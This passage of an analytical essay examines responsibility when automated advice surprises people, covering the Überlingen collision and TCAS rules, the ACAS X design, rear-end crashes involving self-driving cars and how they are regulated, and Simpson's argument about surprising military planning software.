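| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend just as TCAS calls for a climb | TCAS calls for a descent, and the captain complies |
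| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Only one person in the Tupolev's cockpit questioned the descent. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and repeated the TCAS instruction 25 seconds after first mentioning it, but nobody acted on it.

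The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. When he saw the Tupolev descend, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to handling the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

### Which instruction was correct?

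Investigators were able to explain TCAS's behaviour unusually precisely. They recovered a memory chip from the Tupolev's unit and read its stored data on both aircraft. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, then ran three simulations and confirmed that the advisories followed the system's design. The specialists also found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed the advisories.

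The controller's instruction came too late to satisfy the separation rules, but on its own it would have prevented the collision. The accident therefore does not show that the machine was right and the controller was wrong. The Boeing had been flying level at about 36,000 feet, and the collision happened some 1,100 feet lower. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed safely beneath it.

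| | Boeing stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Passes about 1,100 feet below | Collision |
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Passes roughly 700 feet above | Safe separation |

(The left-hand column is a simple calculation from the recorded heights and the standard rate of climb.)

So either instruction could have worked, but the crews needed a rule about which to follow. A rule to follow the controller whenever he contradicted TCAS would not have helped, because he never gave the Boeing's crew a new instruction and they would still have descended as TCAS told them to. Giving priority to TCAS does work, because TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, whereas a controller's instruction to one aircraft comes without a matching instruction to the other.

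TCAS itself had a weakness. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory if a crew did the opposite of what it called for, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified system reversed the advisory, and the aircraft missed each other if the Boeing's crew responded. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, the standards bodies approved a version with better reversal logic in 2008.

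### Why the crew followed the controller

The Tupolev's manual gave conflicting guidance. It described a good lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It listed the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow advisories but called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could easily take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement".

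The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator and, according to their airline, had never received an advisory in flight. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises did not include an advisory that contradicted a controller.

The timing of the controller's instruction also helps explain why the Tupolev's crew followed it. They had been watching the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute when he urgently told them to descend, so they had good reason to think he had seen the problem and dealt with it. They were already descending when TCAS told them to climb, and seconds later the controller repeated his instruction. They could see the Boeing's lights, but pilots can't reliably judge another aircraft's height at night. The BFU investigators think the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken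 first, and accept that the instructor could understandably regard his decision to keep descending as correct.

They also criticise the crew for not considering that the other aircraft had probably received the opposite advisory, which seems to be the most important thing the crew missed. TCAS coordinates its advisories between the two aircraft, though to a pilot an advisory can look like a second opinion on a question the controller has already answered. A crew that rejects its advisory has no way of telling the other crew in time.

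A very similar conflict had already occurred in Japan on 31 January 2001, when a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS called for that aircraft to climb and for the other to descend. The captain of the first aircraft obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They missed each other by less than 200 metres, and about 100 people were injured when the captain manoeuvred at the last moment. A crew made the same mistake at Überlingen 17 months later, and the aircraft collided. International rules at the time still left pilots to choose between the controller and TCAS.

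### Who had to answer for it

German law forbids accident investigators from assigning blame, so the BFU report lists causes instead. It gives two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. It lists ICAO's incomplete and partly contradictory rules and Skyguide's failure to keep its workstations staffed at night as underlying causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide drew the widest criticism and accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

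The controller never stood trial; he was killed in 2004 by a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth was fined. The Japanese courts instead convicted the trainee and the supervisor, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010.

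The Überlingen collision did not create a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. TCAS worked as its designers intended, and the managers did not need to predict its instructions to see that leaving one controller alone with two screens and no working telephone was dangerous. They also had a duty to prevent that danger, and Kiener holds that someone must answer for a harm only if they had such a duty.

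In October 2002, before their final report, the investigators recommended that pilots follow an advisory whatever the controller says, and ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. A pilot must now comply unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Doctors, by contrast, take on legal risk mainly by following unusual advice, and military commanders have more discretion over a machine's plan than pilots have over an advisory.

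The rule also restricts the controller, who must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports an advisory and can only pass on information about other traffic. The controller is then no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that its manoeuvre affects. That responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges the pilot's report of going back to the cleared route or height.

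Much of this was already in ICAO's text in 2002. Read literally, that text relieved the Zurich controller of responsibility for separating the two aircraft as soon as the Boeing left its assigned height, about half a minute before the Überlingen collision. He didn't know this and went on directing the Tupolev. A rule that moves responsibility from one person to another needs a reliable way of telling both of them. The Boeing's crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, as soon as the frequency was free, but nobody heard the report. The investigators therefore recommended sending advisories to controllers' screens automatically.

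Pilots still do not always follow collision advisories. According to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figures cited by The Air Current, 65% of pilots comply with climb advisories and 70% with descend advisories. If the two crews in an encounter decided independently, both would comply only about 46% of the time. Compliance is probably better in real emergencies, because many advisories are unnecessary. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of American TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, and about half of all alerts occur when two aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically while the pilots maintain visual separation. Frequent unnecessary advisories give pilots some reason to doubt later ones.

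### Replacing the rules with a table

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, in 2009. Two of its purposes were to reduce needless alerts and to get rid of rules that engineers could no longer easily change or even justify. Kochenderfer (2010) describes the TCAS logic as hand-crafted over many years and says it contains rules "whose justification has been lost". An engineer can see what such a rule does but cannot find out why it was written.

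The designers of ACAS X do not write rules for choosing an advisory. They write down how aircraft are likely to move, how pilots are likely to respond, and how bad each kind of event would be. A computer then works backwards from possible outcomes, much as the AI Clinician did, and fills in a table of expected costs. The cost of action *a* in situation *s* is

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

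where c(s, a) is the immediate cost. The rest is the AI Clinician's formula with costs in place of points, and it gives the average cost of what may follow. Because the sensors are imprecise, the unit in the aircraft keeps a set of possible situations, each with a weight. Every second it looks them up, averages the costs and chooses the cheapest action.

The largest penalties are for near-collisions, which the designers define as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. There are also penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000 points and a climb advisory has a penalty of 20. If the risk of a near-collision is 0.1% without an advisory and 0.01% with one, the expected penalty is 10 points without the advisory and 21 with it, so the system doesn't issue one. If both risks are ten times higher, the expected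 penalty is 100 points without the advisory and 30 with it, so the system tells the crew to climb.

The system does not learn in flight, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X* describes the approach as machine learning. Its table is finished before takeoff, so testers can examine exactly what crews will use. They can also simulate actions that nobody took, which the AI Clinician's developers could not do for a patient.

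In simulations by Holland and colleagues, for every 1,000 near-collisions that would occur with no warning system, 36 occurred with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. TCAS itself caused about 16 of the 36, and ACAS X caused about 8. By the calculation from the recorded heights, Überlingen also counts as caused by TCAS, since the Boeing would have stayed level without it. However, the simulated pilots responded in a standard way, so these figures are weak evidence about crews who disobey.

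### Optimal advice that pilots would not accept

The engineers went through nine versions of the table in 15 months. All nine were safer than TCAS overall, but the first reversed its advisories nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds, so a crew would have heard a contradictory command about every two seconds.

That sequence was correct only in that it minimised the expected cost the engineers had specified. It did not resolve the encounter, and no crew could have followed it. The engineers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of a second infinite. Reversals fell to about a third of the TCAS rate.

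Altitude crossings were a harder problem. When two aircraft are converging quickly in altitude, the safest advice may be for one to cross the other's altitude. But pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, and such advice may contradict the controller. The first version issued 54% more crossing advisories than TCAS and later reversed many of them. The engineers adjusted the system's penalties until it advised crossings mainly where the aircraft would cross anyway before a pilot could respond to other advice. The last version issued 53% fewer crossing advisories than TCAS.

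The infinite penalty on a second reversal rules it out even in the rare encounter where it would help, so there is some truth in the objection that the engineers were making the advice worse to suit pilots' prejudices. But the advice protects people only if crews follow it, and the Überlingen collision showed that advice can be worse than none when one crew follows it and the other rejects it. The system's measured safety also remained well above that of TCAS.

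The team replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded around busy American airports to find odd behaviour. They examined hundreds by hand, especially those in which ACAS X and TCAS behaved very differently. When they found a bad pattern, they defined it in general terms and searched all the encounters for it automatically. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred dangerously after the first advisory. Otherwise, the first advisory should have been different. This test is sensible because it doesn't fault the system for failing to predict what another pilot would do.

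Comparing the two systems is a good way to find surprises, but it would miss a fault they share. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) instead applied formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of the system rather than relying only on a sample of simulated flights.

### How far ACAS X has got

The American standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, took effect on 28 February 2020, and in March 2022 the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs. In the same briefing, the FAA said it had not yet certified any ACAS Xa equipment. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS X as already in American airspace, but it may be referring to the standard more than to equipment on airliners. The SESAR Joint Undertaking has supported work on whether ACAS Xa is acceptable in Europe, but the European mandate described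 in *TCAS II version 7.1* is for the older system. Most airline crews probably still rely on TCAS II's hand-written rules.

A bill that the House passed in April 2026 would require ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft, on selected civilian helicopters in the airspace around the busiest American airports, according to a House Transportation Committee summary (2026). The bill also addresses the height below which ACAS Xa withholds its advice. Below roughly 1,000 feet, TCAS still warns the crew about nearby traffic but doesn't advise them to climb or descend to avoid it.

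## Self-driving cars whose lawful manoeuvres surprise other drivers

The driver behind a self-driving car has only its brake lights as a warning, whereas airline crews have a rule for responding to a collision warning that surprises them. If the car brakes for a child its sensors have detected between parked vehicles, the driver behind may see no reason for it to slow down. If it stops completely at a stop sign where local drivers usually roll through, the driver behind may already be accelerating. In both cases the car obeys the traffic rules and its engineers would probably have expected what it did, but the driver behind is surprised and may run into it.

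### How often other drivers hit them from behind

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report every crash that causes injury or any property damage. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 crashes from 2014 to 2019 in which the car was driving itself. Rear-end collisions made up 62% of these crashes, and the car was stopped or slowing down in 51%. Rear-end collisions made up a smaller share of a later sample of 145 San Francisco crashes, all involving self-driving cars with a test driver on board. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists "rear end" as the collision type for 29% of the automated cars and 39% of the other vehicles in that sample.

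Rear-end collisions can make up a large share of a self-driving car's crashes simply because it has few crashes of other kinds. A large share therefore doesn't show that these cars brake in ways other drivers can't anticipate, though people often take it as evidence of that. To find out whether other drivers hit these cars unusually often, researchers need to know how far the cars drove.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made that comparison for Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, but they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. From the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, they identified 64 crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police, in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They compared these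 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

(The last two rows cover crashes between two vehicles.)

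Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than cars driven by humans, even though these crashes made up 20% of Waymo's total and 11% of the human total. The estimate is based on 13 Waymo crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. The true rate for Waymo's cars may therefore not be lower than the human rate, but it is unlikely to be much higher.

The reduction is smaller than the one for all crashes. This may be because a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, so this type of crash should fall least. Or surprising braking may cause some extra collisions and cancel part of the benefit. Crash rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

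Studies that depend more heavily on Waymo also report large reductions. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, cites Waymo's own research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that used Waymo data on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, so all these studies cover only the earlier part of its record.

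*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares only the kinds of crashes that occurred, so it needs no mileage data and can include other companies' cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless vehicle hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. Jang notes that abrupt braking could distort this ratio by making other drivers hit the car more often, but finds no sign of it, because the driverless vehicles were not unusually likely to be stationary when the crash happened (52%, against 65% for human-driven ones). This is weak evidence against distortion, since a car hit while still braking is not stationary either.

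Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly* reports a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones in similar conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they crashed 5.25 times as often as human-driven ones at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning. The results are a poor guide to driverless cars because the sample included cars with driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. The study also does not show whether surprise contributed to any of the crashes.

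### Needed and needless braking

None of these figures shows whether the car had a good reason to brake, or to brake as hard as it did. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead and stops there. Another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. If the self-driving car reacts at once, the result depends on how hard it brakes.

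| Braking (m/s²) | Distance the car needs to stop | Gap the driver behind needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 m | 7 m | Car hits the pedestrian |
| 4 | 22 m | 13 m | No collision |
| 6 | 15 m | 20 m | Driver behind hits the car |

The car had to brake for the pedestrian, but not as hard as it did. The company's explanation for the braking and the following driver's complaint about its force could therefore both be true.

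Self-driving cars also brake to avoid collisions that would not have happened. Suppose that hard braking carries a 1% risk of a rear-end collision, and that hitting a pedestrian would be 50 times as bad. If braking would always save the pedestrian, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting someone otherwise exceeds 1% ÷ 50, or one in 5,000. A car that brakes when the risk is just above that level is justified by the evidence every time, but about 4,999 times out of 5,000 nobody would have been hurt if it had driven on. Nearly all of this braking will look needless to the driver behind, who cannot distinguish it from braking caused by a detection error, when the car reacts to a pedestrian who was never there.

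Among 53 of the more serious front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, from several companies, the automated vehicle ran into the other vehicle in about 6%, but the researchers judged it the likely main contributor in 13%. In at least four crashes, therefore, the automated vehicle probably contributed most even though the other vehicle ran into it. The researchers do not report what it did in those four, and needless braking is only one possibility.

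Waymo's own early record is more favourable. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 16 rear-end events, two of them simulated, and in 15 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car. In eight of those 15, the Waymo car was driving straight and was either stopped at a traffic control or slowing gradually. Most of the impacts were at less than 6 mph. Those eight look like ordinary inattention by the driver behind, but they are only about half of the 15.

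### What logs and replay can establish

A self-driving car usually records much more than a human driver could remember, including its sensor readings, the objects its software identified, the paths it predicted for them and the manoeuvre it chose. Engineers can run the software again on this recording and change one thing at a time. If they remove a pedestrian and the simulated car no longer brakes, the pedestrian caused the braking. If the software registered a pedestrian where the camera images show an empty road, the braking was a mistake. Researchers have started to automate this analysis, and *ACAV* (2024) describes a framework for finding causes in recordings of accidents.

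Replay can also test the option the car did not take, which is impossible with a septic patient. But the other people in the recording were reacting to the real car, so once the simulated car behaves differently, engineers have to assume how everyone else would have reacted. In the example above, moderate braking avoids both collisions if the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds. If that driver takes 2 seconds, the gap needed rises from 13 metres to 19, and there is a crash. A company can choose assumptions under which its car could not have done better, so outsiders need to see them.

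The company normally holds the logs, and the public gets a written summary. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the summaries in the federal crash reports had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely. Jang used a language model to identify from the summaries which vehicle had struck the other, with instructions to go by the point of contact and ignore fault. In 26 crashes, separately recorded damage data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model's answer matched in only seven of them, apparently because it was based on the operators' account.

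A language model in a self-driving car can explain the car's behaviour in a sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian who may cross", which a passenger or investigator will understand much faster than a log. Such explanations call for caution, because they may describe what a sensible driver would have been thinking and not what the software computed. The sentence becomes useful evidence if someone checks it by removing the pedestrian from the recording and running it again to see whether the car still slows. Without that check, it adds little to the company's account. The British government decided that explainability did not need its own place among its draft safety principles, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. That decision is defensible if regulators can get the logs, and much less so if they can't.

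### Who answers for the collision

When one car rear-ends another, courts and insurers usually presume that the driver behind was at fault, because drivers must leave enough room to stop. In many American states that driver can rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that the car ahead stopped suddenly without good reason. The presumption is fair in most cases. The driver in the example was only 1.1 seconds behind, and the usual advice is to leave two seconds, which would have been enough even for the hardest braking. But if the car braked without good reason, the proof is in its logs, which the driver has to get from the company whose car is at issue. An injured driver might also sue the manufacturer over a defect, and would need its records for that too.

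In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would require every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the government for whether the car drives safely and legally. With some exceptions, a person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, to compensate other road users, or to pay a penalty. It can also demand information. Withholding or falsifying information relevant to safety is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years, or 14 in some cases where someone dies or suffers serious injury.

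A lawful stop that surprises the driver behind is not an offence, so it would not trigger these powers by itself. Needlessly harsh braking might trigger them, since it could amount to careless driving. A car that often brakes for no reason could fail the Act's separate requirement to be acceptably safe.

Most of this scheme is not yet in force. The official text, current to June 2026, marks the provisions on the responsible company and on the person in the driving seat as prospective. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the rules on permits for passenger services took effect in May. But the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the safety principles, which were still a draft in October, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. So as of December 2026, no company in Britain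 appears to have this responsibility yet. Insurers already meet other road users' claims under an earlier Act, from 2018, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. How insurers will get the vehicle's data was still unsettled in September, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) reports that police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in 2025, when the law allowed them to cite only a human driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles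 (DMV) reviews the incident. A DMV spokesperson said the manufacturer receives the notice because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", a reason that applies even if nobody at the company foresaw the U-turn.

These notices cover only alleged traffic violations, so they also leave out the lawful stop. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a more relevant part of the new rules, which will require companies to report hard braking, although some provisions take effect later than others. A count of hard braking won't show which stops were needed, but a sudden rise after a software update would give the DMV a reason to ask the company why.

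The DMV can also restrict where a company's cars drive. On 17 November 2026 it banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which the cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It could not defend itself with its good record in the insurance institute's study, because that study included no freeway driving.

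### Should a car drive as people expect?

One of the ten British draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner". National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* says this includes behaving in a way that other road users understand. The argument for this is that a manoeuvre that would be best if everyone else reacted perfectly may be a bad one when they don't. This is similar to the argument for retuning aircraft collision advice so that pilots would accept it.

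It seems better to judge whether a manoeuvre is predictable by what a driver who knows the rules should be ready for than by what drivers are used to. People expect some bad driving, and habits differ from one city to another. A car that rolled through stop signs to suit the driver behind would break the law and endanger pedestrians, who are entitled to expect it to stop. A full stop is therefore predictable, even if it annoys people.

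Often the car can do the right thing in a less surprising way. It can still stop fully at the sign but start slowing earlier. It can also adjust to the driver behind it. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) developed a controller that adapts left turns to the human driver following. In the pedestrian example, the best choice was likewise to brake just hard enough to stop in time. Predictability is part of driving well, because a good manoeuvre has to allow for other drivers' reactions.

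A conflict remains when the car detects a small chance of a serious accident and has room only to brake hard. It should brake, because the pedestrian has more to lose than the driver behind. But designers can make such moments rarer by having the car slow down before it reaches places where someone might step out. At 20 mph, the car in the example could have braked gently and stopped in about 13 metres. Slowing down makes the journey longer and may make drivers behind impatient. One respondent told the Department for Transport that human drivers may become more aggressive around a car that seems too cautious.

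## Battlefield plans that a commander would not have chosen

A self-driving car should be predictable to other drivers, but a battle plan often works better if the enemy doesn't expect it. Software that finds options people would miss therefore has an obvious use in military headquarters. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (2024), Simpson imagines a decision-support system that recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send soldiers on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in towns because enemy infantry can get close to them, and Simpson attributes many Russian casualties in the first year of the invasion of Ukraine to commanders who ignored this.

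The program may have a good reason. Its intelligence may suggest that hardly any enemy infantry are nearby, and that a tank could dislodge troops on the far side of the town before they finish preparing positions that would deny the commander a bridge. But she may see only the recommendation. Simpson thinks that if the commander approves the plan and the tank crew dies, most of the responsibility lies with the people who tested and authorised the program.

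### Evidence from games

Simpson expects that these systems will sometimes confirm or slightly improve on what a commander would have done, and will sometimes recommend something that looks wasteful or dangerous. He thinks the second kind of advice offers the largest military advantage, and that in giving it the program may show what he calls unpredictable brilliance.

His evidence comes mainly from games. Besides move 37, he cites the poker program Libratus, which beats people with betting tactics that players generally consider poor, and AlphaZero, which will give up its queen in chess for a better position. He also cites OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 with unusual aggression and beat professional teams. He suggests several reasons for such behaviour, including that the programs practise on far more games than a person could play, have a single objective, and lack the fear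 and bravado that affect soldiers' decisions.

These examples are evidence that military systems will surprise people, but weaker evidence that the surprises will be good. Simpson calls move 37 decisive, but later analysis of the game doesn't support that. Poker and Dota 2 are closer to war than Go is, because the players hide information from each other. But in all of these games the program could practise on the same game it would later play, and an army can't do that with its next war.

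### The AlphaDogfight trials

Simpson's one military example is a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020) reports that the program from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in the final on 20 August. The program trained by reinforcement learning in more than 4 billion simulations, according to the technology site DIGIT.

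Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes how the program flew in the earlier rounds, against other programs. It turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun as the two aircraft neared each other, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots are not normally allowed to face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other.

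The rule against this tactic suggests that human pilots had already imagined it, although the article calls it unimaginable for them. They avoid it because it is extremely dangerous. It is also hard to do, because the pilot is busy avoiding a crash in the split second when a shot is possible. The tactic was surprising in the sense that a trained pilot would not have chosen it.

It was correct by the contest's narrow standard. The Decoder, a news site about AI, notes that the simulated jets had a forward-facing gun but no missiles. The program also had perfect information about the fight, as The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) points out, and nobody could die in a collision. But the program had to stay within the forces a human pilot could survive, and it could not learn between fights.

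If the program and the pilot had been equally good, the program would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights. So the program was probably better than this pilot at this contest. But the pilot changed tactics and survived longer with each fight, and pilots who had practised against the program for months might have done better.

DARPA (2020) planned to move on to real aircraft and to measure how much pilots trusted the programs. In 2024 it announced that AI programs had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in 21 test flights over California. In September 2023 one had flown close-combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft flew at each other nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots in the X-62A did not have to take over during these fights. DARPA did not disclose who won. The tests are good evidence that such software can control a real fighter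 in close combat, but they do not show that the head-on attack would work, because 2,000 feet is 20 times the distance of the closest passes in the simulator.

### What the commander can check

A commander who receives a surprising plan has to decide whether to trust the program or herself. Simpson argues that the commander can't assess the plan on its merits, because it is a bad plan by the accepted principles of her profession. She can rely only on what she knows about the program's general reliability. The result won't show whether she chose correctly either, since nobody can find out what the rejected plan would have achieved.

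*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, distinguishes the problem of trusting planning software from that of trusting software that identifies enemy vehicles. General reliability is a reasonable basis for trusting identification software, because operators can in principle check an identification and retrain the model if it was wrong.

However, Simpson's claim seems too strong for his own example. The success of the tank plan depends largely on whether enemy infantry are in the town. Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of success if there are none and a 20% chance if there are some, while sending soldiers on foot has a 60% chance either way. The tank is then the better choice if the chance that infantry are present is below about 43%. The commander can estimate that chance herself without knowing how the program works, and she may be able to send a drone to look.

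This works only if the program reports the assumptions behind its plan and somebody confirms that the recommendation changes when those assumptions change. Engineers can do a similar test on a self-driving car by removing a pedestrian from its recording and running the software again. Other plans may depend on hundreds of small judgments, with no single fact to check. KataGo's developer thinks move 37 was like this, and Simpson is probably right about such plans.

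### Would a record from exercises carry over to a real enemy?

The commander would normally have used the program in exercises before relying on it in war. Simpson accepts that this experience reduces the need for trust but denies that it eliminates that need. A planning program is useful only if it predicts what the enemy will do, and in an exercise somebody else plays the enemy. Real enemies also adapt, so the program's track record goes out of date during the war.

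He is right, and more exercises would not solve the problem. If 45 of a program's 60 surprising plans succeeded in exercises, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 64% to 86%, but only for further exercises against similar opponents. KataGo, for example, lost nearly every game to the opponent that researchers had trained to beat it. An enemy with a copy of a planning program could look for weaknesses in the same way.

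Combat would provide more relevant evidence. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start operating by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. That is a sensible policy for drones, which are used in combat often enough to build up a record. A headquarters makes far fewer major decisions, and a single victory would be a poor reason to trust the program that recommended the plan.

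Simpson's point about the enemy also weakens his conclusion. If exercises are a poor guide to a new enemy, the people who tested the program don't know how well it will do against that enemy. A commander who has been fighting that enemy for a month may know more than they do. Simpson says she has to confirm that the program suits her situation before relying on it, and against an enemy who adapts, confirming this is a large part of the decision.

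### Who bears the extra risk

Simpson also observes that an unusual plan nearly always shifts risk from some soldiers to others. One group may be safer because it has joined a larger formation, while another is more exposed.

In a hypothetical case, a conventional attack gives each of 100 soldiers a 5% chance of being killed, so the commander expects five deaths. An unusual plan gives each member of a four-person tank crew a 50% chance and each of the other 96 soldiers a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths falls to about three, but the crew's risk is ten times higher. Simpson thinks lower overall risk or a better chance of success can justify such a shift. He adds that the soldiers affected may not know their risk has changed.

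Commanders have always shifted risk in this way, with or without software. But a commander who devised the plan herself can tell the crew, or a later inquiry, why that crew had to take the risk. If she adopted the plan because the program is usually right, she can justify relying on the program but not choosing that crew.

### Responsibility without blame

Simpson uses the example of a future gun system that defends a ship against drones to show that a human's approval may mean little. The system must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. She is "in the loop", meaning the system needs her authorisation to attack, but she has five milliseconds for each target. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for a mistake, because she had no chance to make an informed decision. He argues that a surprising recommendation reduces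 a commander's responsibility in a similar way.

The comparison doesn't work well for control. A commander may have hours to decide, and Simpson himself says the commander could use accepted military standards to defend rejecting the program's advice. She doesn't know whether the plan is good, but she is aware of that, which makes her more like the driver with epilepsy, who knowingly took a risk, than like the woman holding down the button.

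Unlike Matthias, Simpson finds no gap in responsibility. He holds that some person or institution is always responsible, and that for a surprising plan it is mainly whoever authorised the program and regulates its use. But he thinks someone can be responsible for a death without being to blame for it. If the expected benefits of using a system justified the risk to innocent people, there may be deaths for which nobody deserves blame.

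He sets strict limits on this for autonomous weapons. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an army without them would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. An army may not make its own soldiers safer by endangering civilians.

If the commander escapes blame for following the program, she also gets no praise when the plan succeeds. Simpson extends this to recommendations she would have chosen anyway, and he expects a "post-heroic era" in which nobody becomes famous for generalship. The extension is hard to accept because a commander can judge a conventional plan herself, so she knows enough to earn praise or blame for approving it. She could also earn credit for knowing which surprising plans to reject, if a record of her disagreements with the program showed that she was good at it.

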